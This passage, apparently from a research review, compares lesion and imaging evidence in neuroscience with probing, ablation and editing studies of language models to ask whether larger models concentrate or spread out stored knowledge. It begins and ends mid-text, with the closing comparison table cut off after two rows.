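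The most direct tests of whether editing confirms a location used models with six billion parameters (Hase and colleagues), seven billion (Wang and Veitch) and eight billion (Chen and colleagues). Editing can also change the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model, but nobody has shown at that size that the edit site is where the model stored the fact. This gap matters little for correcting an outdated answer but a great deal for unlearning hazardous knowledge, because a fact that an edit overrode but did not remove may come back under a different wording or in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

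## What did neuroscience learn when lesion studies and brain imaging disagreed?

Neuroscientists have two main ways to study where knowledge is located in the human brain. Functional imaging measures brain activity while someone performs a task. Its most common form, functional MRI (fMRI), detects changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in nerve-cell activity. Researchers compare two conditions, such as reading about a person's beliefs and reading about a physical event, and look for regions where the signal differs. Lesion studies test which abilities people have lost after a stroke, disease or operation has damaged part of the brain.

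Imaging shows that a region is active during a task, but the person might be able to do the task without that region, which lesion studies can test. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023), in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, describe the two methods as complementary, because imaging finds regions involved in a function and lesions find regions essential to it. They add that if the results disagree, researchers need to rethink both the data and their interpretation.

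### From Broca to Lashley

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the lower part of the frontal lobe. But the German neurologist Carl Wernicke soon argued that an area's role in language depends on its connections to distant areas.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley later spent years looking for the physical trace of a memory. He removed different parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from rats and tested what they could still do. According to Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, he concluded that the volume of cortex removed mattered, but not its exact location. He proposed that intact cortex could take over the functions of an injured part, which he called equipotentiality. But a later researcher, Thomas, reexamined some of Lashley's data and found that damage to the parietal cortex impaired maze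 performance regardless of the volume of the damage.

Running a maze may seem to depend on the whole cortex because it uses sight, touch, smell and movement, which each have their own location. From the 1950s, more specific tests of individual patients again favored localization. The best-known patient, H.M., had great difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed tissue that included most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe.

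### Active but apparently not needed

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. By the early 2000s, many imaging studies had found activity in the medial frontal cortex, on the facing inner surfaces of the two frontal lobes, when healthy people used this ability. Some researchers concluded that the region was critical for it. Bird, Castelli and colleagues (2004) tested this conclusion in *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'*. They studied G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher whose stroke had damaged the territory of the anterior cerebral artery on both sides of her brain. They knew of only 13 earlier cases of such damage.

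Many patients in earlier lesion studies had head injuries, which can cause widespread damage that scans miss. G.T.'s damage was easier to outline. Bird and colleagues scanned her brain at one-millimeter resolution and plotted the activity peaks from ten imaging studies on the scan. The lesion covered much of the cortex those studies had implicated. They then gave her five kinds of test, several of which other researchers had already used in imaging studies.

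| Task | G.T.'s score | Average of healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering pictures into stories that depend on what characters think | 3 of 3 | Full marks, so no comparison |
| Explaining bluffs, white lies and mistakes in short stories | 16 of 16 | Full marks, so no comparison |
| Recognizing that an accidental breach of manners is embarrassing | 10 of 14 | 13.3 |
| Noticing that someone has made a tactless remark | 8 of 10 | 9.5 |
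| Choosing the right description of animated triangles that trick or persuade each other | 2 of 4 | 3.0 |

Only the score for embarrassment was significantly below normal. The animation test had just four items of this kind, so it could have missed a moderate impairment, as Bird and colleagues acknowledge. The short stories are better evidence, because G.T. made no errors on a type of test that had activated the medial frontal cortex in three imaging studies. Her stroke did leave her with severe planning problems, and her delayed recall of a story was below the first percentile.

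Bird and colleagues concluded that the tissue G.T. had lost was not necessary for theory of mind, at least for its more intellectual side. They also considered why it is active in healthy people:

- Some tissue that the lesion spared may have been enough.
- The region may be necessary for learning to understand other people in childhood but not for doing so as an adult.
- It may help only in complex and unfamiliar social situations, which the tests did not reproduce.
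- Theory of mind may rely on a network that can lose one part and still work.

The review *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* reports more cases in which lesions confined to the medial prefrontal cortex left theory of mind intact. Lesions elsewhere have had more effect. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction, another region that imaging had linked to theory of mind. Both failed to take another person's belief into account unless the researchers told them to consider what that person thought or would do. Many of G.T.'s tests asked directly about the characters' thoughts, so they might not have revealed such a problem.

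### Needed but apparently not active

The evidence conflicts in the opposite direction for the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, often called the brain's fear center. In a typical fear-conditioning experiment, a person sees two neutral pictures, and an electric shock often follows one but never the other. After some learning, the picture paired with the shock produces bodily signs of fear, such as wider pupils, even when no shock follows.

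*Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) describes three patients. One, with damage to the amygdala on both sides, learned which pictures or sounds came before an unpleasant event but never developed a bodily response to them. Another, with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, developed the response but could not learn those facts. The third, with damage to both structures, acquired neither. *Impaired fear conditioning following unilateral temporal lobectomy in humans* (LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues, 1995) also reports weaker conditioning after surgery on one temporal lobe, although such operations remove more than the amygdala.

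Opposite losses in two patients are more informative than one loss alone. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, explains that if a patient fails one task and passes another, the failed task may be harder. Difficulty alone can't explain both results if a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Researchers call this pair of results a double dissociation. Here it suggests that the bodily response and the factual knowledge depend on different structures, but it doesn't show whether the amygdala stores the link between picture and shock or only passes it on to the body.

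If the amygdala is essential, imaging should presumably show that it responds more to the threatening picture. *Neural correlates of human fear conditioning and sources of variability* (2025) pooled fMRI data from 1,888 healthy people and found no significant difference in amygdala activity. The estimated effect in the left amygdala was 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.26, and the right was similar. This is consistent with a small response or none, but not with a large one. The same data showed clear activation in other regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

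A common explanation is that fMRI measures the amygdala poorly because nearby air-filled cavities weaken the signal. Visser, Bathelt and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat*. They showed 98 people pictures of two faces and two houses, and sometimes paired one face and one house with a shock. The amygdala responded strongly to faces compared with houses, so the scanner could detect its activity. But it didn't respond more to the threatening pictures, and parts of it responded more to the safe ones, even though the participants' pupils showed that they had learned which pictures could come with a shock. Several samples in the pooled study closely match Visser and colleagues' three experiments in size and age, so the two results aren't fully independent, but those samples make up only about 5% of the pooled total.

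Some imaging studies, including *Whole brain correlates of individual differences in skin conductance responses* (2022), do find the expected response. In rats, *Hemodynamic responses in amygdala and hippocampus distinguish between aversive and neutral cues* reports that blood-oxygen signals in part of the amygdala differed between threatening and neutral cues after only ten training trials. The human response may therefore be real but hard to detect. In *Amygdala Adaptation and Temporal Dynamics of the Salience Network in Conditioned Fear*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2018) investigated whether it fades over repeated trials. If it does, averaging over all the trials would hide it.

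Another possibility is that some nerve cells respond to threat while others in the same small area respond to safety. If 100 cells fire for the threatening picture and another 100 fire equally strongly for the safe one, the area's total activity is the same for both, even though it contains enough information to tell them apart. Comparing averages would miss this difference, but analyzing the pattern across cells might find it.

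### Degeneracy and damage at a distance

Neuroscientists once hoped that imaging and lesions together would reveal which regions were both sufficient and necessary for a task. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, describe how the idea of degeneracy undermined this hope. In a degenerate system, different parts can each produce the same function, so the function may not depend on any single part. For example, people can remember that two items belong together by recalling them as a unit or by retrieving each item and the link between them. The second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus, so a study's result may depend on which strategy its participants chose.

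The table shows what researchers would find in four simple systems with two regions, A and B.

| How the system works | Is A active during the task? | Damage to A only | Damage to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does the task alone | Yes | Task fails | Task fails |
| Either A or B can do the task | Yes | Task survives | Task fails |
| B does the task, and A merely responds to it | Yes | Task survives | Task fails |
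| B does the task through fibers that pass through A | Perhaps not | Task fails | Task fails |

The second and third systems give identical results in every column, although A can do the task in one and contributes nothing in the other. Only damaging B alone would distinguish them. G.T.'s case has the same ambiguity. The alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues describe are an example of degeneracy in language models, because each set can supply the same fact.

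The last row of the table shows how a lesion can mislead researchers about where an ability is located. Damage in one region can also change activity in distant, physically intact regions, which neurologists call diaschisis. Ptak and colleagues note that the distant activity can increase or decrease. Joutsa and colleagues give the example of amnesia, which can follow damage outside the hippocampus. A lost ability therefore shows that the damage disrupted something the ability needs, but that thing may be outside the damaged region.

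The effects of separate lesions also don't simply add up. In visuospatial neglect, a patient ignores one side of space, often after damage to the parietal cortex. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* (Xu, Jha and Nachev, 2018) cites evidence that a second lesion, in an area of the opposite frontal lobe that helps control eye movements, can completely reverse the condition. No one could have predicted this by studying each area separately.

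Lesion studies are also hard to interpret because brains change after an injury. Bird and colleagues first tested G.T.'s theory of mind within 13 weeks of her stroke and thought it unlikely that her brain had reorganized so quickly. Even if it had, they noted, other regions must have been capable of supporting theory of mind.

### Lesion maps that follow the arteries

Studying more patients helps with individual differences, but it can't remove an error that all the patients share. Strokes follow blood vessels, so certain areas tend to be damaged together. Suppose an ability depends on area A, and damage to either half of A destroys it. Area B is irrelevant to the ability but is supplied by the same artery. Of 40 stroke patients, 10 have damage to the front half of A and to B, 10 have damage to the back half of A and to B, and 20 have damage elsewhere. The 20 patients with damage to A have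 all lost the ability. Each half of A is damaged in only 10 of them, but B is damaged in all 20 and in nobody else, so a point-by-point comparison would pick B.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is with scans of 581 real strokes. They simulated the deficits so that they would know the true location of each function. For each of 90,469 tiny blocks of brain tissue, they labeled every patient whose stroke included that block as impaired, then ran the standard analysis to see where it placed the function. The center of the area it identified was on average 15.7 millimeters from the true location, which is far enough to be in the wrong lobe. The errors tended to follow the branches of the arteries, so scanning more stroke patients would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

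Using whole anatomical areas instead of tiny blocks gave a similar average error of 15.9 millimeters. In one simulation, damage to either of two areas that researchers had linked to neglect caused the deficit. The standard analysis placed the function between them, in the superior temporal gyrus, where an earlier study of real patients had located neglect. The earlier result could have arisen from damage to the two other areas, though the simulation doesn't prove that the study was wrong.

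Mah and colleagues then trained a classifier on the whole pattern of damage. It detected 80% of the simulated deficits, correctly identified 97% of the patients without one, and gave the most weight to the two areas responsible for the deficits. They caution that this approach needs hundreds or thousands of patients and may not work when more areas are involved.

Xu and colleagues distinguish two problems that researchers often confuse. If a function is spread over several areas but the damage is random, the standard analysis needs more data but will mostly identify the right areas. If the damage follows a pattern, the analysis can be wrong no matter how much data researchers collect, even when the function depends on a single point.

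Studying metabolic lesions, which are areas of unusually low sugar use, can reduce the problem. *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition* (Jha, Teotonio and colleagues, 2020) studied 159 people with epilepsy who had these lesions but whose brains looked intact on MRI. In 1,333 stroke lesions, damage at one point strongly predicted damage at neighboring points along the same artery. The metabolic lesions showed little of this pattern, and they also included areas that were underactive because they had lost input from elsewhere.

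### Mapping lesions to networks

Lesion network mapping tries to use a lesion's effects on distant brain regions as evidence. Lesions in different places that cause the same symptom may all belong to one network. Researchers look up each lesion's connections in a connectome, an atlas of brain connectivity built from scans of many healthy people, and search for regions that all the lesions connect to. Joutsa and colleagues describe a study of eleven lesions that had relieved patients' tremor. The lesions were in different places but shared a connection to a part of the thalamus that surgeons already target to treat tremor.

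A methodological critique by van den Heuvel and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argues that the maps largely reflect the connectome itself, so that very different conditions produce similar networks. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version of the calculation. Let C be the table of connection strengths between all pairs of regions, and let ℓ be the average pattern of damage across patients. The resulting map is

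m = Cℓ = Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ · ℓ) uᵢ

where the uᵢ are the connectome's basic patterns and each λᵢ is the strength of one pattern. If the first pattern is much stronger than the rest, it dominates the map for almost any set of lesions.

For example, suppose there are only two patterns, with strengths of 50 and 5. One group of lesions contains them in the amounts 0.5 and 0.5, and another in the amounts 0.5 and −0.5. The groups have a cosine similarity of zero. Multiplying each amount by the pattern's strength gives the maps (25, 2.5) and (25, −2.5), which have a similarity of 0.98, so the method makes two unrelated conditions look almost identical.

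Comparing patients who have the symptom with patients who don't partly answers this objection. In the example, subtracting one map from the other cancels the dominant pattern and leaves (0, 5). Joutsa and colleagues describe a study that made such a comparison, between lesions that ended smokers' addiction and lesions that did not. A comparison group doesn't help if the two groups' lesions differ for some unrelated reason, such as the kind of stroke. A stronger test would be to treat patients at the predicted site and compare the results with treatment at another site. For addiction, Joutsa and colleagues leave it to future work to establish whether the new targets improve treatment.

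### Lesions in a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and recorded which games still started.

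Disabling any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of a similar number had no effect. Some of the rest were needed for only one game. Each of these carries out a tiny electrical operation that has nothing to do with any particular game, but one game happens to need it in a situation that the others never create. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

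The lesions were exact, and the experiment had no problems with recovery or individual differences. The causal results were also correct, since Donkey Kong did fail without those transistors. But it would be a mistake to describe a component's function in terms of the behavior the researcher chose to test. Testing more games would probably have shown that some transistors that seemed specialized for one game were not, but it would not have revealed the arithmetic and memory operations the chip uses to run every game.

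### Applying the lessons to language models

A probe resembles brain imaging because it finds activity that accompanies a piece of knowledge. The answer may not depend on that activity, as with the medial frontal cortex and Gurnee and colleagues' neurons for facts about people. If a probe reads only a layer's average activity, it can also miss information carried by the pattern across neurons, as fMRI may in the amygdala. Visser and colleagues' comparison of faces and houses suggests a control, which is to check that the probe can find other knowledge in a layer before concluding that the knowledge in question is absent.

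Ablating part of a model resembles lesioning part of a brain. If the model still answers correctly, it may have used a backup, which researchers can look for by ablating parts together as well as separately. If the model fails, they still have to find out what it has lost. A double dissociation helps, such as when ablating one set of neurons removes knowledge of viruses but spares knowledge of chemistry, and ablating another set does the reverse. General damage or a difference in difficulty between the two subjects would be unlikely to explain both results.

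Ablation in models also has a problem like the one arteries cause in lesion studies, where a stroke damages neighboring regions together. Ablating a whole layer removes everything that the layer does, and under superposition even a single neuron takes part in many features. Researchers can't separate the effects of components they always remove together, however many prompts they test. They can reduce this problem by varying the groups so that each component is sometimes removed without its usual neighbors. They can also follow Mah and colleagues and test a localization method on a model in which they already know the correct location. Comparing the results with those for random components is another useful check, as Wang and Veitch's edits to random attention heads showed.

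Language models can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a model with seven billion parameters and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. Unlike a patient's gradual recovery, this compensation happens while the model processes the same prompt, with no change to its weights. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, can teach models to cope with missing parts, but self-repair also appeared in models trained without it.

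To measure self-repair, researchers compare how much a component directly adds to the right answer's score with how much that score falls when they remove the component. Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the score for the right answer, "Seattle", but removing the head lowers the score by only 1.2. Later parts of the model have restored 0.8, or 40% of the head's direct contribution. Measuring only the drop would underestimate what the head normally does.

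Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this effect for individual attention heads in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes raised the score above its original value. Part of it occurs because a model rescales its running state to a standard size before producing its output. If removing a head shrinks the state from a length of 10 to a length of 8, the rescaling enlarges every remaining contribution by 25%. They found that this step could account for up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head also contributed to the repair, because they do less once the head is gone.

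Finding self-repair in models of several sizes doesn't show that it gets stronger as models grow. If it does get stronger, ablating a single component would have less effect in larger models even if their knowledge were no more spread out. Comparing ablation results across model sizes therefore requires measuring self-repair too.

In other respects, models are far easier to study than brains. A researcher can ablate one part of a model, restore it exactly and then ablate another, so every ablation starts from the same undamaged network. G.T.'s doctors had no scores on these tests from before her stroke, and nobody could give her a different lesion for comparison. Causal tracing also has no equivalent in studies of human lesions.

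Even so, nobody can test every combination of parts. The neurons of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model form roughly 137 billion pairs, and a fact with three backups would survive the removal of any pair. Researchers have to choose which neurons to group before they begin, and a poor grouping can hide a backup, just as a shared artery can hide which brain area matters.

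## Do larger language models spread knowledge out or concentrate it?

To learn what happens to knowledge as models grow, researchers have to apply the same method to models of several sizes, preferably ones that differ in little else. They have done this with probes, ablation and fine-tuning, and the results seem to conflict. In larger models, a probe can usually detect a feature from fewer neurons, but switching off a single neuron appears to do less damage.

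### Probes need fewer neurons in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, the programming language of code, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each feature and layer, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept the most heavily weighted neurons, and trained a new probe on those alone. They repeated this with fewer neurons each time, going from 256 down to one.

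They scored each probe on text it had not seen before, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. If a neuron fires on 90% of French passages, but only 60% of the passages it fires on are French, its recall is 0.9, its precision is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.72. For each model, Gurnee and colleagues reported the score from the best layer.

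On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same score, but this varied by category. Programming languages and facts about people could be read from fewer neurons as the models grew, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models seemed to have the most concentrated representation, perhaps because a larger model divides a feature such as capital letters among several more specialized neurons.

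Larger models have one advantage in this comparison, because they have more neurons to try in a one-neuron probe. The largest has about 524,000 and the smallest only 12,000, so the largest is more likely to have a neuron that happens to match the feature. This can't be the whole explanation, because the extra neurons should have helped with the simple text features too.

Larger models also learn more facts, which makes the result for facts about people harder to interpret. If a small model never learned someone's occupation, a probe can't detect it, however many neurons it uses. Suppose a probe with 256 neurons scores 0.70 in a small model and 0.95 in a large one, while a one-neuron probe scores 0.60 in the small model and 0.75 in the large one. The single neuron is more informative in the large model, but its score is a smaller fraction of the 256-neuron score (79%, down from 86%). Some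 of the apparent concentration could reflect how much the larger models have learned, rather than a more compact way of storing the same facts.

### Removing one neuron does less damage

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that fire almost exclusively on French text. They fixed one such neuron at zero and measured how much the model's loss, or prediction error, rose on French passages. The loss rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion. Predictions for text in other languages hardly changed.

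So knowledge became more concentrated with size when measured by probing, but less concentrated when measured by ablation. Both can be true because probing finds the smallest set of neurons that reveals a feature, while ablation measures how much the model depends on the neurons removed. Suppose a small model has one neuron that detects French, which classifies 90% of passages correctly, and a large model has 40 such neurons, each of which classifies 98% correctly. A one-neuron probe does better on the large model, since it needs only the best of the 40. But ablating one neuron removes the small model's whole French signal and only a fortieth of the large model's.

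The probe also doesn't reveal the other 39 neurons, because once it has one good French neuron, adding another that carries the same information barely improves its score. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the smallest probe may miss important neurons that are redundant.

The small effect could have causes other than redundant French neurons. Later layers may compensate for the missing neuron, as in the self-repair experiments in the previous section. The larger model may also be better at predicting French words directly from the words before them, so it relies less on a general signal that the text is French. Ablating a single neuron can't distinguish between these explanations.

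How spread out the knowledge appears also depends on whether one counts neurons or measures their share of the model. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and ablating one neuron in it did about one-fortieth as much damage. The damage was therefore about the same relative to the share of the model removed. If the effects simply added up, removing 43 such neurons from the large model would do roughly as much harm as removing one from the small model. The large model's handling of French would then be spread over far more neurons, but they would make up about the same share of the model. This calculation uses one neuron in each of two models and rounded percentages, so the close match may be a coincidence. The effects may also not add up, particularly if some neurons can compensate for the loss of others.

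Detecting French text requires only one neuron that reliably responds to French, and a larger model is more likely to have one. But removing the model's ability to use French would also mean dealing with everything else in the model that supports it.

### The Parameter Specialization Score

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, used ablation to study knowledge about particular subjects. They chose 525 subjects from Wikipedia, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, and had a language model write ten multiple-choice questions about each. They then tested each subject in four steps:

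1. They ran the model on the ten questions about the subject and on 50 questions about five unrelated subjects, and recorded each neuron's average activation for both sets.
2. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the size of the difference between the two averages.
3. They ablated the top 10% in every layer except the first five, which they left intact because early layers handle basic text processing.
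4. They asked both sets of questions again. They then repeated the test with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the neurons ablated.

If the ablated neurons specialize in the subject, the model should lose more accuracy on that subject than on the others. The Parameter Specialization Score (PSS) measures this gap:

PSS = |A_unrelated − A_subject| / A_before

A_unrelated and A_subject are the model's accuracies on unrelated questions and on subject questions after ablation, and A_before is its overall accuracy before ablation. If a model starts at 80% and ablation leaves it at 70% on unrelated questions and 50% on subject questions, the score is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The final score is the average over the five budgets.

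Hong and colleagues calculated the score for five sizes of Qwen1.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Parameters | Accuracy before ablation | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.61 | 0.019 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.61 | 0.044 |
| 4 billion | 0.73 | 0.075 |
| 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| 14 billion | 0.82 | 0.184 |

The score also rose in Google's Gemma 2 family, from 0.057 with two billion parameters to 0.138 with nine billion. Hong and colleagues conclude that superposition decreases with size, so that each neuron in a larger model deals with a narrower range of knowledge.

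### What else could raise the score?

The budgets in this test are very large. In a model with as many neurons as the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, 10% would be about 52,000 neurons and 50% about 262,000. By comparison, Dai and colleagues' "knowledge neurons" averaged about four per fact. A high PSS would therefore show that some neurons matter more for a subject than others, but not that the knowledge has a small, identifiable location.

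The score could also rise because larger models withstand ablation better. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on four-option questions. If ablation damages a small model so badly that it is almost guessing on every question, its two accuracies will be nearly equal, no matter how specialized its neurons were.

A hypothetical case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the ablated neurons in two models are equally specialized, so that in both models accuracy above chance is 30% lower on the chosen subject than on unrelated questions.

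| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy on unrelated questions after ablation | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on the subject after ablation | 0.285 | 0.53 |
| PSS | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The larger model's score is about six times as high only because ablation did less general damage to it. Researchers could test for this by ablating the same share of randomly chosen neurons at each model size and comparing the losses. Hong and colleagues don't report such a control.

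A model with higher starting accuracy also has more to lose, but this probably explains less of the trend. If ablation reduced accuracy on the subject to chance and left everything else intact, the score would be 0.59 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model and 0.70 for the largest, an increase of less than a fifth. The measured score rose almost tenfold. The two smallest models also had the same accuracy, but the larger one scored more than twice as high. The reported error ranges for those two scores overlap slightly, so this comparison is only suggestive.

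The numerator of the score has another weakness, since an improvement on unrelated questions widens the gap as much as an equal loss on the subject. Hong and colleagues found that ablating 5% to 10% of the neurons sometimes made models better at unrelated questions than before. In a model that starts at 80% accuracy, a two-point gain on unrelated questions with no loss on the subject would produce a score of 0.025, which is higher than the smallest Qwen1.5 model's score.

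Evidence from a wider range of models doesn't isolate the effect of size. Across 20 models from ten families, Hong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between PSS and accuracy on the same questions, which is not a correlation with parameter count. Part of the correlation follows from how PSS is measured, because a model that is guessing has no specific knowledge for ablation to remove. Higher-scoring models also tended to be newer. Several of the 20, including GPT-J, Pythia, Falcon and MPT, have about six or seven billion parameters, so differences among them must come mainly from training and design.

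PSS can change a lot without any change in model size. Hong and colleagues measured it at ten points during the training of OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published intermediate versions. Both accuracy and PSS stayed close to zero for the first 210,000 steps. By step 510,000 accuracy had clearly improved, but PSS was still below 0.1. It rose noticeably only between steps 610,000 and 910,000. If a larger model has also had more training, the training could therefore explain its higher PSS.

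Hong and colleagues also found higher scores for popular subjects than for obscure ones in two models with about seven billion parameters. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which they confirmed closely track how often a subject appears in a large training dataset. If the score does measure concentration, knowledge that is rare in the training data, presumably including detailed instructions for building weapons, might be among the most diffuse. But accuracy was also lower for obscure subjects, so this comparison has some of the same problems as the one between small and large models.

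Hong and colleagues also trained Qwen2-7B on additional texts about ten subjects. Updating only the neurons most active for those subjects raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77 and PSS from 0.124 to 0.133. Updating all the feed-forward neurons raised accuracy only to 0.73 and lowered PSS to 0.110. The researchers see these results as evidence that specialization helps a model use its knowledge. The changes in PSS are no larger than the reported error ranges, but the gain in accuracy suggests that the choice of neurons to train matters even at a fixed model size.

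### An early hint from fine-tuning

Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, also suggested that larger models store knowledge in a less distributed way. They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 language model with 60 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters to answer everyday questions, such as where someone is likely to find a nail. They used 30 examples of each of 23 kinds of question, then compared each version's weights before and after fine-tuning.

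To measure concentration, Da and colleagues sorted the weights in each matrix by how much they had changed and calculated how much of the total change came from the most altered weights. In larger models, a much smaller share of the feed-forward weights accounted for the change. They inferred that extra capacity lets a model keep different pieces of knowledge more separate, which makes them easier to access.

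This result is about the share of weights that changed, and the trend could reverse for the number of weights that changed. The largest T5 model has about 180 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the share had fallen from 50% to 5%, for example, the number would still have grown about 18-fold.

The measure also doesn't show where the models' existing knowledge was. Da and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly changed the attention layers in the part of the model that writes the answer, while the feed-forward weights changed relatively little. They attributed this to the model already having the commonsense knowledge from its original training and now learning how to express it. If so, the altered weights show where the model learned a new way of answering, and the facts behind the answers could be stored elsewhere, in few weights or many.

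### How concentrated is recall in current models?

Recent studies have examined larger or newer models in more detail. Most cover one model at a time, so they can't establish a trend, but they indicate roughly how many neurons are involved.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a particular task. They started with grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the difference between the model's scores for the two words shows how strongly it does so. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They then calculated how much of the original preference was left:

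faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the difference between the scores, measured in the full model, with only the circuit active, or with every neuron at its average. If "are" leads by 6 points in the full model, 5.8 with only the circuit active, and 1 with every neuron at its average, faithfulness is (5.8 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 96%.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, or about 0.04%, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Replacing their activations with average values removed nearly all of the preference, so the set as a whole was also necessary. The count includes only feed-forward neurons. The whole mechanism is larger because attention layers also move the relevant information between words.

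The measured size of the circuits depended heavily on the choice of unit. Earlier researchers had often used the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output vector as units, instead of the neurons that contribute to that vector. Circuits measured that way had about 100 times as many units. A better method of ranking the neurons shrank the circuits further. A comparison across model sizes would therefore have to use the same unit and ranking method throughout, or a large difference could come from the measurement alone. Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, but to check that neurons were a good unit in other models rather than to compare circuit sizes.

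Facts are harder to localize than grammar. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five answers. They picked 23 of these that were easy to interpret and sorted them into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

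Changing the activation of just one neuron in the group for naming capitals switched the model's first choice from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Like the hypothetical location component in the first section, this neuron seems to signal what kind of answer the question calls for, rather than storing the capitals themselves.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). The model has about 35 billion parameters but uses only around three billion for each token. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its feed-forward blocks on every run, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

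This shows that the model relies on a small share of its neurons at any given moment, but a fact could still depend on a larger share, because the set of weak activations changes with the input. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons and uses a different 80 for each of three wordings of a question. Ablating the other 92% each time would do little harm to the answers, but the fact would involve up to 240 neurons overall. Loss on ordinary text is also a poor test of whether a model retains rare facts, since the model could lose thousands of them with little effect on its average error.

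Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that accounts for nearly all of their effect. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a more informal essay by Cammarata for the same company, reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, and around 7% had two related jobs. The results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cammarata warns that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it.

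If these results hold up, superposition is less of an obstacle to studying neurons than many researchers believed. But the results are about how many roles each neuron has, and localization depends on how many neurons a piece of knowledge involves. Even if every neuron had one clear role, a model could still use hundreds of them to answer a question about Texas.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a research program at Anthropic, examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. Even so, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

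One of their examples shows why readable neurons may still be difficult to edit. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. The neuron has an obvious role in both facts, but removing it to suppress information about the program could also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. A developer would need to find neurons specific to the program or change how the model combines the shared ones.

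### Comparing the results

The table summarizes the comparisons that cover more than one size.

| Study | Range of sizes | Kind of localization | Trend by count | Trend by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, probes | 70 million to 6.9 billion | Representational | More concentrated on average, with exceptions | More concentrated on average |
| Gurnee and colleagues, ablation of a French neuron | 70 million and 6.9 billion | Causal | More spread out | About the same, if effects add up |
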